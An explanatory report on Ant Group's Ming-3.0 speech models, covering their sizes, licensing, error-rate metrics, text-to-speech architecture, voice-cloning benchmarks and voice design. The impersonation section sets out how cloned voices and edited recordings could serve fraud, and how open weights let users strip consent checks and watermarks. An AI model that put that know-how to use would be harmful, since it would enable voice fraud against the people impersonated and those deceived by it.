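# Ant Group's Ming-3.0 speech models

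## What Ant Group released

Ming-3.0 is a family of five speech models that Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment app Alipay, released on 20 October 2026. Two of the models turn text into speech, two answer questions about recordings, and one transcribes speech. According to a message from Ant's model team, relayed by the business news outlet 第一财经 in *蚂蚁百灵开源Ming-3.0语音系列模型* (2026), the models are intended for voice creation, analysis of long speech and transcription for business. Developers can use one model or combine several.

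That team, called 百灵 (Bailing) in Chinese and Ant Ling in English, has two main lines of models. Ling, the text line, consists of large language models, which write by predicting one small piece of text after another. Ming is the multimodal line, which Ant Ling describes as working across text, images, audio and video. The two lines have started to overlap. Ling-3.2-flash, which came out on 6 November, accepts images and video as well as text, according to *蚂蚁百灵大模型 Ling 3.2 Flash 发布*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (IT Home). The article does not list audio as an input.

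Ant Group's earlier general-purpose Ming models each combined many functions in a single system. Ant Ling's *Ming*, a product page that predates the new release, traces them from a first version in May 2025 to Ming-Flash-Omni 2.0 in January 2026, and advertises one model "replacing multiple specialized models". According to its model card, inclusionAI's *Ming-flash-omni 2.0*, version 2.0 takes in images, text, video and audio and produces images, text and audio. The Ming-3.0 speech series is instead a set of specialized models. Ant had already been moving in that direction with Ming-UniAudio in October 2025 and Ming-Omni-TTS in March 2026. The press reports give no reason for the split, though cost is an obvious possibility, since a company that only wants phone calls transcribed doesn't need image generation.

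### The five models

Text-to-speech (TTS), also called speech synthesis, converts written text into spoken audio. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) transcribes spoken audio into text. An audio language model also takes audio as input, but it can do more than transcribe, such as answer questions about a recording, summarise it or converse.

| Model | Task | Input | Output | Reported size | Download page | API access |
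|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming-3.0-tts-0.5B | Text-to-speech | Text, plus a description of a voice or a reference recording, and directions for the performance | Speech | "0.5B" in the name; full count not found | Hugging Face, ModelScope | Yes |
| Ming-3.0-tts-tiny | Text-to-speech | As above | Speech | Not found | Hugging Face, ModelScope | None reported |
| Ming-3.0-audio-flash | Audio understanding and conversation | Recordings, including long ones | Transcripts, summaries, analysis, structured output | Not found | Hugging Face, ModelScope | Yes |
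| Ming-3.0-audio-tiny | Audio understanding and conversation | As above | As above | Not found | Hugging Face, ModelScope | None reported |
| Ming-3.0-asr-tiny | Speech recognition | Speech, plus a list of likely names and terms (hotwords) and the preceding conversation | Transcript | Not found | Link not found | Yes |

The last two columns follow IT之家's release report, the fullest of the news accounts. Hugging Face and ModelScope are websites that host models for download. On Hugging Face, the files are under inclusionAI, Ant's account for open-source projects. An API lets a developer's program send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. Ant offers API access through its Ling Studio service. Anyone who only wants to try audio-flash can select it on Ling Studio's chat page.

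According to the reports, tts-tiny and audio-tiny are available only to people who run them on their own hardware. The recogniser is the only model with a reported API but no download link. The press coverage attributes support for voice descriptions and performance directions to the "tts series" as a whole, and does not specify whether both TTS models handle them equally well. Nor does it specify whether both audio models handle long recordings equally well. The table does not show these uncertainties.

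### Where Ant says it uses them

Ant says it already uses several of the models in its own products. For the TTS series, the news portal 凤凰网's *蚂蚁百灵开源Ming-3.0语音系列* (2026) lists the main chat and voice calls of Afu, Ant's health app, along with cloned voices of doctors (new speech synthesised in the voice of a reference recording) and an office tool called Xiaohu. For the recogniser, it lists Afu's assistant for doctors, search in Alipay, live voice conversations in the insurance assistant Yi Xiaobao, and identity checks.

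The recogniser and the TTS models can also work together. asr-tiny transcribes the user's spoken question, another system, presumably a language model, writes the answer, and a TTS model reads it aloud. Engineers call such a chain a cascade because each model works on the output of the one before.

Ant says its two audio models, audio-flash and audio-tiny, avoid a weakness of older cascades, in which a recogniser first writes a transcript and a second model then analyses it. The transcript leaves out tone of voice, background noise and often the identity of the speakers. Neither 凤凰网 nor IT之家 names an Ant product that runs on either audio model. Every product they name uses the TTS series or the recogniser.

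The list suggests that Ant trusts these models enough to use them with patients and paying customers, a sign of confidence that many model releases lack. But it is the company's own account, and the reports give no figures for it, such as call volumes or error rates, and don't specify which of the two TTS models Afu uses. TechNode's *Ant Group open-sources Ming-3.0 speech models with voice design and audio understanding* (2026), the English-language report, repeats a shorter version of the list, attributes it to Ant, and cites IT之家 as its source, so it adds no independent confirmation.

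### How big the models are

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts and that determine what the model does with an input. "0.5B" means half a billion parameters. Models with more parameters tend to produce better results, but they always need more memory.

A speech system's parameter count can be ambiguous because the system has several parts. The backbone is a language model. The audio parts typically include an encoder, which converts sound into numbers the backbone can process, and a vocoder, which converts numbers back into a sound wave. A model's name may count only the backbone. vLLM's *Ming-omni-tts-0.5B*, a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, covers the predecessor of Ming-3.0-tts-0.5B. It explains that the 0.5B refers to the backbone alone, and puts the whole download at about 1.6 billion parameters.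 At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, that is roughly 3.2 gigabytes, rather than the 1 gigabyte implied by the name.

Other developers' files show a similar gap. The programmer Simon Willison found that the download for Qwen3-TTS, a speech model from Alibaba, is 2.52 gigabytes for the version labelled 0.6B and 4.54 gigabytes for the one labelled 1.7B. At two bytes per parameter, they would be 1.2 and 3.4 gigabytes. Ming-3.0-tts-0.5B may well follow the pattern of its predecessor, but no Ming-3.0 document confirms this.

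"Tiny" and "flash" are even harder to interpret. In Ant's text line, Ling-3.0-tiny has 7.9 billion parameters in total and Ling-3.0-flash has 124 billion, according to Ant Ling's developer blog. Both are mixtures of experts, meaning that they contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each piece of text. Ling-3.0-tiny activates 1.3 billion parameters at a time and Ling-3.0-flash activates 5.1 billion. The total determines how much memory a model needs, and the active part largely determines how much computing each step takes.

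Those figures may not apply to the speech models, because even among the text models "flash" seems to indicate a position in the product range rather than a fixed size. Ling-3.1-flash, which Ant released on 15 October, five days before Ming-3.0, has about 560 billion parameters with 25 billion active, according to IT之家's *蚂蚁百灵开源 Ling-3.1-flash AI 模型，最高支持 1M 上下文*. In late November, Ant released another 124-billion-parameter model but labelled it "air", according to IT之家's *蚂蚁 Ling-3.2-air 模型发布并开源*.

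The names of the two TTS models don't show which is bigger. If tts-tiny were as large as Ling-3.0-tiny, it would have nearly sixteen times as many parameters as a 0.5B backbone, but it could be the smaller of the two if "tiny" simply means small. The difference matters to anyone choosing hardware. Ant says Ling-3.0-tiny can run on a MacBook. Ling-3.1-flash took up about 534 gigabytes before Ant compressed its weights to 292, and even the compressed version was tested on four server-grade processors.

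### Licence and documentation

The Chinese reports all call the release 开源, "open source", but "open weights" is the safer term. It means the developer has published the trained parameters, so others can download and run the model. It does not imply that outsiders can see the training data or repeat the training, and it does not specify what users may legally do with the files.

Searches turned up no licence for Ming-3.0, no full parameter counts, no list of supported languages, no proper description of the training data and no technical report. Ant may still have published some of these, since licences in particular are usually on the download pages. Ant's developer blog has posts on Ling-3.0-tiny, including its parameter counts and number formats, and on Ming-Omni-TTS, but as of 23 November it had none on Ming-3.0. The fullest description of the data found is for asr-tiny. IT之家 and 凤凰网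 both report that Ant assembled high-quality material in Mandarin, English and dialects, together with special terms from particular fields. Neither outlet reports which dialects were included, how many hours of recordings there were or where they came from.

The licence is the missing detail with the most immediate consequences, because it determines whether businesses can use the models. Ant released *Ming-UniAudio*, an earlier audio model from the same family, under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. It may have done the same here, but a business could not safely assume so. Anyone can also download Boson's *Higgs TTS 3* speech model, but its licence covers only research and non-commercial use.

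The phone maker Xiaomi disclosed more when it released its audio model MiDashengLM-7B in August 2025. It used the Apache 2.0 license and published the exact mix of its 77 training-data sources, as 聯合新聞網's *小米聲音理解大模型MiDashengLM-7B 全面開源* reported. Such a list lets outside researchers check whether the training data included a particular dialect, or whether a test set had leaked into it.

### How to read an error rate

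Most test results for speech models are given as a word error rate (WER) or a character error rate (CER). Both compare a transcript with a correct reference text and count wrong words or characters (substitutions), missing ones (deletions) and extra ones (insertions).

error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words or characters in the reference

Suppose a doctor says "please take two of the white tablets after each meal" and the recogniser writes "please do take ten of the white tablets after meal". "Ten" for "two" is a substitution, the missing "each" is a deletion and "do" is an insertion. Three errors in ten spoken words give a WER of 30%. The formula weights all three equally, although the extra "do" is harmless and "ten" could put somebody in hospital. The rate can also exceed 100%, because a bad transcript can add any number of words.

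Chinese writing puts no spaces between words, so testers usually count characters instead of words. If the reference is 每天吃两片药 ("take two tablets a day", six characters) and the transcript has 十 (ten) where 两 (two) should be, the character error rate (CER) is one in six, or about 17%.

Testers also use the same measures for speech synthesis. They have the model read a text aloud, run the audio through a speech recogniser, and compare the transcript with the original text. A low error rate means that the speech was intelligible, at least to that recogniser. It does not show that the voice sounded natural, and the recogniser may have made some of the errors.

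*M5-TTS* (2026), a paper on a very small speech synthesiser, reports typical error rates. When cloning voices, the model had a character error rate (CER) of 1.37% on a standard Chinese test and a word error rate (WER) of 2.91% on the English counterpart. These rates aren't directly comparable, because one counts characters and the other counts words. The model's CER was 17.48% on the harder part of the same test suite, so an error rate means little without the name of the test.

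The lack of a published language list for Ming-3.0 matters because an earlier Ant model performed poorly in German. *MINT-Bench* (2026), a multilingual test of speech models that follow written instructions, included Ming-omni-tts-0.5B, which had a German word error rate (WER) of 53.4%, or roughly one error for every two words. A larger model from the same generation, Ming-omni-tts-16.8B-A3B, had a WER of 10.7%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had 1.6%. Ming-3.0-tts-0.5B may do much better than its predecessor, or Ant may not have intended it to support German. Until a language list or a new test appears, anyone planning to use it outside Chinese and English would do well to test it on their own sentences first.

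## How the models turn text into speech and copy a voice

The Ming-3.0 documents found for this report don't describe the design of the two text-to-speech models or give test scores for them. The closest available documentation is for their predecessor, Ming-omni-tts. The design details and scores below are therefore for Ming-omni-tts or even earlier Ant models, and Ant may have changed the design since.

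### From text to waveform

Ming-omni-tts produces sound at 44.1 kilohertz, so each second of speech consists of 44,100 numbers (samples), each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. A language model predicting them one at a time would need more than 2.6 million steps for a minute of speech.

The model works on compressed audio instead of raw samples. A separate component, the audio tokenizer, converts every 80 milliseconds of sound into a latent frame, a short list of numbers representing it. A second of speech takes 12.5 frames, and each frame replaces 3,528 samples.

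The tokenizer is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which trains two neural networks together, an encoder that compresses the sound and a decoder that rebuilds it. For each number in a frame, the encoder outputs a range of likely values, and the decoder learns to rebuild the sound from any value in that range. This helps the decoder tolerate small errors when a language model later predicts the frames.

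An outside developer, akshatvishu (2026), adapted the 0.5B model to run on vLLM's software and listed its parts in *Add Ming-omni-tts dense 0.5B pipeline*. The parts work in a loop:

1. The backbone, a small language model of Alibaba's Qwen2 type, reads the text, any instructions and the speech produced so far. It outputs a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes what should come next.
2. The generative head turns the hidden state into a patch of four latent frames, or 0.32 seconds of sound.
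3. The aggregator, as its name suggests, probably condenses the new patch into a single input for the backbone's next step.
4. The stop head estimates whether the speech is finished. If it isn't, the loop starts again.

The tokenizer's decoder then converts the latent frames into a waveform. The download is much bigger than "0.5B" suggests because it also includes the parts outside the backbone.

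For one minute of speech, the arithmetic is:

latent frames = 60 seconds × 12.5 = 750

backbone steps = 750 / 4 = 187.5, so 188

That is about 3.1 steps a second, the rate given in inclusionAI's *Ming-Omni-TTS*, Ant's own post on the model. akshatvishu's test results match this rate, with one 29-patch clip lasting 9.28 seconds, or exactly 0.32 seconds per patch. vLLM's sample command for the model limits output to 200 new tokens. If each token is one patch, the audio stops at 64 seconds, so anyone narrating a longer text would have to raise the limit or split the text.

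Fewer steps save computing time and limit the build-up of errors. The backbone predicts each patch from its earlier predictions, so a small early error can grow. *Ming-Flash-Omni* (2025), which describes a larger Ant model with a very similar speech design, gives this error growth as a reason for choosing a low frame rate.

The model can generate speech faster than real time on an Nvidia L4, a modest server graphics card. Ant's original code took an average of 0.69 seconds to produce each second of sound over ten test cases, and akshatvishu's version took 0.56 seconds after a warm-up run.

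In a live conversation, the wait before the first sound matters more. akshatvishu measured a wait of about 3.4 seconds without streaming and 3.5 seconds with the default streaming setting. Streaming didn't help, probably because the default setting collects 25 patches, or eight seconds of speech, before decoding anything, and the test clips averaged only about six seconds. Collecting five patches instead cut the wait to 0.9 seconds. akshatvishu kept the slower setting as the default because the faster one gave different results from the standard version on a podcast-style conversation.

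### Continuous frames and discrete tokens

Many speech models use discrete audio tokens instead of latent frames. Their tokenizers replace each slice of sound with the number of the closest entry in a codebook, which is a fixed list of sound patterns. If a codebook had entries for a vowel at 200 hertz and at 210 hertz but none in between, a vowel at 204 hertz would come out at 200 hertz. Engineers call this rounding error quantization loss.

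Real codebooks capture many features at once, but they are still finite. The sample script for Alibaba's CosyVoice 3 in vLLM's *Text-To-Speech*, a guide to running various speech models, allows for 6,561 different speech tokens, so each token can carry less than 13 bits of information. The numbers in a latent frame can take any value that the computer can store, so they can represent a value such as 204 almost exactly.

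Discrete tokens have advantages, though. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), a paper on a model from the Korean company Naver, describes them as compact and well suited to generation one step at a time. A language model already chooses each piece of text from a list, and it can choose sounds the same way. Naver's model uses 25 discrete tokens a second for speech, but it also has a continuous encoder, because continuous features preserve more of the acoustic detail, rhythm and melody of speech.

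Ant wanted to avoid separate representations for understanding and producing speech, so *Ming-UniAudio*, the 2025 model that introduced its continuous speech tokenizer, uses the same features for both. The tokenizer, MingTok-Audio, produces 50 frames a second. Ant found this rate redundant for speech generation and reduced it to 10 before the frames reached the backbone. Ming-omni-tts later switched to the 12.5-frame-per-second tokenizer and grouped its frames into patches.

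Without a codebook, the model also lacks an easy way to stop, because its continuous output can't include the special "end of speech" token that a discrete model can use. Ant therefore added a small classifier that decides at every frame whether to stop. During training, the last frame of each recording was the "stop" example. Ant ignored the three frames before it because the exact end of an utterance is hard to mark. For the "continue" example, Ant used whichever remaining frame the classifier rated most likely to be the end.

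*Ming-UniAudio* reports two tests relevant to whether continuous frames are worth the added difficulty. In the first, Ant encoded and decoded real recordings, then compared the results with the originals. On PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality that has a maximum of about 4.5, MingTok-Audio scored 4.21 in Chinese and 4.04 in English. The best of seven discrete tokenizers scored 2.71 and 2.43.

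The gap is very large, but the comparison was uneven. A frame of many continuous numbers can hold far more information than a discrete token, so better reconstruction is to be expected. The frame rate alone doesn't explain the result, because two of the discrete tokenizers ran at 50 and 80 frames a second and still scored below 2.4.

The second test is more informative because it measures finished speech. Ant compared a text-to-speech model built on MingTok-Audio with its own earlier discrete model, using the same training data and model size. The error rate fell from 1.69% to 1.04% in Chinese and from 4.31% to 1.54% in English. The synthetic voices' similarity scores against the reference voices rose from 0.68 to 0.75 in Chinese and from 0.51 to 0.68 in English.

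This is decent evidence for the continuous approach, but some of the improvement may come from a difference between the two tokenizers other than rounding. Ant trained the new one with the help of a language model, so that its features would reflect the meaning of speech as well as its sound.

### How the generative head fills in a patch

Many different patches can be correct for the same hidden state from the backbone, because a speaker can say the same word a little higher, slower or more softly. A network trained to predict the frames directly would learn to output the average of these possibilities, which would sound dull and blurred. The generative head instead learns to turn random noise into one plausible version.

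Ming-UniAudio, Ming-omni-tts and Ming-Flash-Omni all appear to use flow matching for this part, although Ant's names for it are confusing. *Ming-UniAudio* has a "diffusion head", inclusionAI's post on Ming-omni-tts has a "DiT head" (short for diffusion transformer, a type of network), and *Ming-Flash-Omni* has a "flow-matching head". Diffusion and flow matching are closely related methods of turning noise into data, but their training objectives differ. The appendix of *Ming-UniAudio* specifies flow matching, and akshatvishu's list of parts for Ming-omni-tts-0.5B includes flow-matching modules and a component called FlowLoss.

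In flow matching, the head learns the direction in which to move from noise towards real speech. Let x₀ be random noise, x₁ the true latent frames from a recording, and t a number between 0 and 1. The training program mixes the two:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

The head receives the mixture xₜ, the value of t and the backbone's hidden state h. It has to predict the velocity, which on this straight path is simply x₁ − x₀. Training minimises the average squared error:

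loss = average of ‖ v(xₜ, t, h) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

Here v is the head's prediction. As an example with a single number, take noise of −0.4, a true value of 0.8 and t = 0.25. The head receives the mixture, 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and should predict the velocity, 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2.

To generate speech, the head starts with fresh noise and adjusts it in small steps, each in the direction the head predicts, until the noise becomes a patch of latent frames that fits the hidden state. Different noise produces a slightly different reading of the same words.

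Ant also used a common technique called classifier-free guidance. It hid the backbone's hidden state from the head in a random 10% of training cases, so the head learned to predict both with and without it. During synthesis, the program can exaggerate the difference between the two predictions to make the output follow the text and instructions more closely.

Ant tried two networks for the head of its earlier model. A transformer with 0.1 billion parameters had an average error rate of 1.29% across Chinese and English, and needed 0.61 seconds of computing per second of speech. A simpler network with 1.2 billion parameters had a higher error rate, 1.47%, but needed only 0.41 seconds. But Ant had trained the transformer for more than twice as many steps, so these results don't show which network is better. Training the head on speech generation alone before joining it to the full model clearly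 helped. In a small-scale experiment, skipping this step raised the Chinese error rate from 4.6% to 10.0%.

### Copying a voice from a recording

Ming-omni-tts clones voices "zero-shot", meaning without retraining for each new speaker. The user supplies a recording of the voice along with the text, and the model receives information about the voice in up to two ways.

One is a speaker embedding, a kind of voiceprint. A separate speaker-recognition network reduces the recording to 192 numbers that describe the voice, largely independently of the words. The backbone's prompt has a place for these numbers.

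The other is the recording. The tokenizer converts it into latent frames, which go into the prompt with a transcript, as though the model had just generated that speech. The model then continues with the new text, and the most natural continuation has the same voice, pace and mood. This is why zero-shot cloning with Ming-omni-tts requires a transcript as well as a recording, according to vLLM's guide.

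The second method copies more than the voice, which isn't always desirable. For instance, when a user wants a Mandarin speaker's voice in Cantonese, a continuation might keep the Mandarin accent. vLLM's instructions for dialects therefore tell the user to supply the recording for the speaker embedding without a transcript.

*Ming-Flash-Omni* describes a two-stage training method for separating a voice from its mood. The model first learned to produce speech from text, and only then received voiceprints together with written instructions. Because it could already pronounce words, it quickly learned to take the voice from the voiceprint and the manner of speaking from the instructions. Other developers add special network components for this, and Ant's report presents its own method as a simpler alternative.

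Rival systems generate sound in different ways, but they need similar input from the user to clone a voice. In CosyVoice 3, a language model generates discrete speech tokens, and a second stage uses flow matching and a vocoder to turn them into a waveform. The Base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from a recording and its transcript or from a voiceprint alone. Zhipu's GLM-TTS needs a recording of 3 to 10 seconds.

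### How close the copies are

The usual test of voice cloning is Seed-TTS-eval, from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Each test item has a short recording of a real person and a new sentence. The model has to say the sentence in that person's voice, and the result is then measured automatically in two ways.

A speech recogniser transcribes the result, which gives an error rate. A speaker-recognition model then converts both the synthetic speech and the reference recording into lists of numbers, a and b, and the test computes how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

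speaker similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means that the speaker-recognition model detects no difference between the voices. Real recordings of one person score below 1 because people never sound exactly the same twice. The table's results for human speech, which are useful for comparison, come from *Fun CosyVoice3 0.5B 2512*, the model card of CosyVoice 3. The other figures come from the comparison that Ant published with Ming-omni-tts. Lower error rates and higher similarity scores are better.

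| Speech from | Chinese error rate | Chinese similarity | English error rate | English similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 1.26% | 0.755 | 2.14% | 0.734 |
| Ming-omni-tts-0.5B | 0.87% | 0.72 | 2.19% | 0.61 |
| Ming-omni-tts-16.8B-A3B | 0.83% | 0.75 | 2.02% | 0.62 |
| CosyVoice 3, 0.5B | 1.16% | 0.780 | 2.02% | 0.718 |
| CosyVoice 3, 1.5B | 0.71% | 0.775 | 1.45% | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-TTS (12Hz), 0.6B | 0.92% | not given | 1.32% | not given |
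| Qwen3-TTS (12Hz), 1.7B | 0.77% | not given | 1.24% | not given |
| Ming-3.0-tts-0.5B and tts-tiny | none found | none found | none found | none found |

In Chinese, Ming-omni-tts-0.5B makes slightly fewer errors than the similarly sized versions of CosyVoice 3 and Qwen3-TTS, but the difference doesn't mean much. The speech recogniser used to count errors transcribes all the synthetic Chinese voices in the table more accurately than the human recordings. At error rates this low, a difference of two or three characters in a thousand may depend more on the recogniser than on anything a listener would notice.

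English is a clearer weakness. Ming-omni-tts-0.5B has about the same error rate as the small CosyVoice 3 and a considerably higher one than Qwen3-TTS. Its similarity score of 0.61 is also far below CosyVoice 3's 0.718. The much larger Ming-omni-tts-16.8B-A3B barely improves on that score, so the cause is probably the training data or the method rather than the size of the backbone. Other models were better choices than Ming-omni-tts for voice cloning in English, and it would take new test results to show whether Ming-3.0 has caught up.

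CosyVoice 3's similarity scores in Chinese are higher than the score for real recordings of the speakers. A cloning model tends to copy the microphone, room and mood of the reference clip as well as the voice, while a person's second recording may differ in all three, so a higher score doesn't mean that the copy sounds more like the speaker than a real recording does.

The published error rates also need some caution, because Ant has reported two different sets for CosyVoice 3. Ant's comparison gives the larger CosyVoice 3 an error rate of 0.71% in Chinese and 1.45% in English. *Ming-UniAudio*, also from Ant, gives 1.12% and 2.21% for a model with the same name and size. The lower rates may come from a version with additional training, but the table doesn't list such a version. CosyVoice 3 is ahead of Ming in Chinese at 0.71% but would be behind it at 1.12%.

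### Impersonation

The same technology that lets Ant offer clones of doctors' voices also lets a stranger copy someone's voice without permission. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, advertises that the Base version of Qwen3-TTS, which anyone can download, can clone a voice from three seconds of audio, so a voicemail greeting is long enough. Alibaba also sells an online cloning service that needs the same amount of audio and can reproduce the voice in ten languages, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's new Qwen models can clone voices from three seconds of audio*.

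Ming-omni-tts can clone a voice with a recording, a transcript and one graphics card. With the faster streaming setting, it starts speaking in under a second, which is quick enough for a fraudulent phone call if another program supplies the words. Judging by the similarity scores, its Chinese clones would probably be more convincing than its English ones. The test involves no human listeners, so it doesn't measure how often a clone would fool a worried relative.

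Forgers can also alter recordings of real speech. Ant released an editing version of Ming-UniAudio that changes words in an existing recording according to written instructions. In one of Ant's demonstrations, the model changes the amount of a betrothal gift from 20,000 yuan to 50,000 yuan. In Ant's tests, it made the requested substitution correctly in 77% of Chinese cases and 66% of English ones. The English edits often damaged the rest of the sentence, where the error rate was 18%, compared with 5% in Chinese. The tool was unreliable in 2025, but a forger can try repeatedly and keep the best result.

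**Consent checks** can work when a company runs the model on its own computers. The company can, for example, ask the speaker to read out a random sentence and refuse to clone any voice that doesn't match. Chinese rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require less than that. A service that edits voices must prompt its users to tell the person concerned and get that person's separate consent.

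Once the weights are public, users control the software and can delete any check. akshatvishu's version of Ming-omni-tts accepts a speaker embedding as well as a recording, so people can share someone's voice as a list of 192 numbers, without the original clip. A developer can prevent this only by withholding part of the system, as the French company Mistral seems to have done with Voxtral TTS. The downloadable model comes with preset voices, and vLLM's guide marks cloning as "capability gated upstream", meaning that Mistral decides who gets it. This is the most effective of the measures here, but it also takes the feature away from honest users.

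Watermarks are faint signals in the sound that a matching detector can find. They can help a platform recognise speech generated by companies that add them. In a system like Ming-omni-tts, the simplest place to add a watermark is after the decoder, but anyone with the code could remove that step. Training the decoder itself to produce the mark would make removal harder. Even then, compressing the audio or re-recording it through a loudspeaker may weaken the mark. A neural tokenizer could also weaken or remove it, because it rebuilds the sound from a compressed version and may not have been trained to preserve the mark. A missing watermark doesn't show whether a recording is genuine, because most genuine recordings have none and generated ones may have lost theirs.

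Detection software looks for traces that synthesis leaves in the audio, so it doesn't need the forger's cooperation. It is usually trained on examples from known models, which makes it less reliable on a new model until the detector's makers have collected samples from it. A phone line can also obscure the traces. A detector is little help to someone who answers a call from a familiar voice and has a few seconds to react. Calling back on a known number is a better defence, and so is a bank that doesn't accept a voice alone as proof of identity.

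China's labelling rules for AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. Services must add a label that people can notice, which for audio can be a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for these labels, and users who post synthetic material must declare it. The rules also forbid maliciously removing the labels.

These rules suit openly distributed audio, such as an audiobook or advertisement, but do much less against private fraud. A criminal who runs a downloaded model won't add a label, and a phone call doesn't pass through a platform that checks metadata. The rules also allow a service to omit the noticeable label at a user's request if it explains the user's duties and keeps a record.

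No Ming-3.0 document found mentions a consent check, a watermark or a detector for cloned speech. IT之家's report mentions the doctors' voices but not how Ant obtained permission to use them. The earlier documents don't mention these safeguards either. inclusionAI's post on Ming-omni-tts presents cloning only as a feature. *Ming-Flash-Omni* describes safety training, but it covers harmful requests and sensitive topics such as drugs, violence and politics.

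The licence may not restrict voice cloning either. The software company Mixpeek lists Ming-omni-tts-0.5B under Apache 2.0, which has no clause on consent or impersonation. Ant may still apply checks and labels in its own apps and paid API, where Chinese law gives it reason to, but these would not protect anyone from a person running the downloaded files.

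## Describing a voice and directing a performance

A written instruction to a speech model can describe both who is speaking and how that person delivers a particular line. Ant calls the first Voice Design and the second director mode. According to IT之家, users of the Ming-3.0 text-to-speech models can describe a voice in words or supply a reference recording, then explain how the emotion of a line should change, which words to stress and how to pace it.

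The article gives no syntax or examples for these features. Searches found no test of them in Ming-3.0, so the Ant scores below are again for Ming-omni-tts.

### One line, two kinds of instruction

Suppose an audiobook producer writes the following. It is an illustration and may not match the format that Ming-3.0 expects.

- Voice: a woman of about sixty, with a low and slightly hoarse voice.
- Line: "You kept the letter. All these years, you kept it."
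- Direction: begin in surprise and soften into tenderness. Stress the first "kept". Pause for about a second after "letter".

The voice description should hold for the whole book, while the direction applies to this line only.

To stress "kept", an English speaker usually makes it longer, louder and higher in pitch than the words around it. Stressing "letter" instead would suggest that the other person had thrown everything else away. The pause is simpler because it is only silence in a known place. Ming-omni-tts produces speech in 0.32-second patches, so a one-second pause takes about three patches.

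The change of emotion is probably the hardest part, because the model has to spread it across the whole line. A five-second line has about sixteen patches, and the woman has to be recognisable as the same person in all of them.

The boundary between voice and delivery isn't always clear. *MINT-Bench* builds its test from ten attributes, with age, gender, pitch and texture classed as timbre, and speed, volume, emotion, accent, personality and tone classed as style. Other researchers treat accent as a trait of the speaker. Both make sense, since people have accents of their own and actors can put on different ones.

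Ant's examples for Ming-omni-tts mix the two kinds of instruction. Some sample prompts in inclusionAI's post fill in twelve fields, including gender, age, pitch, clarity, emotion and personality. One describes an older man with a warm, weathered voice who moves from nostalgia to a calm request. Another specifies occasional emphasis and short pauses, but not which words to emphasise. The main addition in director mode may therefore be the ability to choose which words to stress.

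An audiobook producer who sends the same voice description with each of 2,000 lines may get a slightly different voice each time. The producer could instead generate clips until one sounds right, then use that clip as the reference recording for the rest of the book. Ming-3.0 accepts reference recordings, but the press reports don't specify how well it follows performance directions when copying a voice.

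### Learning from described recordings

A model learns to follow such instructions by training on recordings paired with transcripts and written descriptions. Given the transcript and description, it has to predict the recording. The word "hoarse" helps it predict hoarse recordings, so over many examples it comes to associate the word with the sound.

Paying people to describe millions of recordings would be expensive, so developers automate the work. *EMILIA2* (2026) presents a dataset of 229,000 hours of speech and explains how its makers did this. Programs first estimate the speaker's age, gender, accent, pitch, emotion, speed and loudness. A language model then turns the estimates into written instructions. About 4.8 million examples in the dataset have these instructions.

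For recordings longer than 30 seconds, the programs also mark when the emotion, speed or loudness changes. Director mode needs this kind of information, but for single lines, which are usually much shorter than 30 seconds.

In *VoTSpeech*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) labelled voice and delivery separately. For voice, they gave an audio language model several recordings of the same speaker, had it list lasting traits such as perceived age and vocal texture, and attached that description to all of the speaker's recordings. For delivery, the model described each recording individually, including details such as stress, changes of tempo and how the emotion develops.

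The model wrote two drafts each time. A second language model compared them, discarded the example if the drafts seriously contradicted each other, and otherwise removed any conflicting details. This catches random mistakes, but not mistakes that appear in both drafts.

### Why one description fits many voices

A description such as "a woman of about sixty with a low, slightly hoarse voice" fits thousands of people. It leaves out most of what distinguishes their voices, such as the shape of their vowels or the rhythm of their speech, so the model has to supply those details. A description *c* therefore defines a probability distribution over voices, p(voice | *c*), rather than a single voice. A reference recording narrows that distribution to nearly one person's voice.

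Ming-omni-tts uses flow matching to turn random noise into speech. Flow matching suits this situation because different noise can produce a different voice that fits the same description.

In most systems, the instruction is simply extra text in front of the line. The model starts speaking, and the voice takes shape along with the first sounds. VoTSpeech, published in October 2026, instead generates a representation of the voice before any speech:

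1. The backbone reads the instruction, up to a marker. It hasn't seen the line yet, so the words of the line can't influence this step.
2. A small flow-matching network uses the backbone's hidden state to turn random noise into a voice latent, a list of numbers that represents the intended voice.
3. The system gives the voice latent to the backbone, which plans the speech, and to the network that produces the sound.
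4. The backbone reads the line, and the system generates the speech.

During training, the target for the voice latent comes from the real recording:

voice target = normalised [speaker embedding, average of the latent frames]

The average adds general qualities of the sound that the speaker embedding may omit.

Averaging over the whole recording also removes timing information. The voice latent can represent the voice of a hoarse sixty-year-old woman, but not a stress on the first "kept" or a change from surprise to tenderness halfway through. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these details still depend on the backbone. Their method is therefore more useful for voice design than for anything like director mode.

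### InstructTTSEval

InstructTTSEval, a public benchmark from 2025, measures how well speech models follow written instructions. It has three tests, each less explicit than the one before. The examples here are invented:

- Acoustic parameters: "Low pitch, slow speed, quiet, slightly hoarse, with the pitch falling at the end."
- Descriptive style: "A tired, affectionate voice that grows softer."
- Role play: "A widow discovers that her brother has saved her old letter."

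In the role-play test, the model has to infer how such a person would sound. A language model that can process audio then judges whether each clip matches its instruction, and the score is the percentage of clips that pass.

The original judge, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, is no longer available. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) replaced it with the regular Gemini 2.5 Pro in *JoyAI-Voice 2.0*, a report on a speech model from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Yang and colleagues also used the regular version, and rejudged every system in their comparison. Their scores may not be comparable with those from the original judge.

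The table shows results in Chinese, as percentages. The second column gives the paper's own model, to identify which comparison each row comes from.

| System | Comparison | Acoustic parameters | Descriptive style | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming-omni-tts-0.5B | VoTSpeech | 84.9 | 72.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-TTS 1.7B, voice design version | VoTSpeech | 87.1 | 76.0 | 55.2 |
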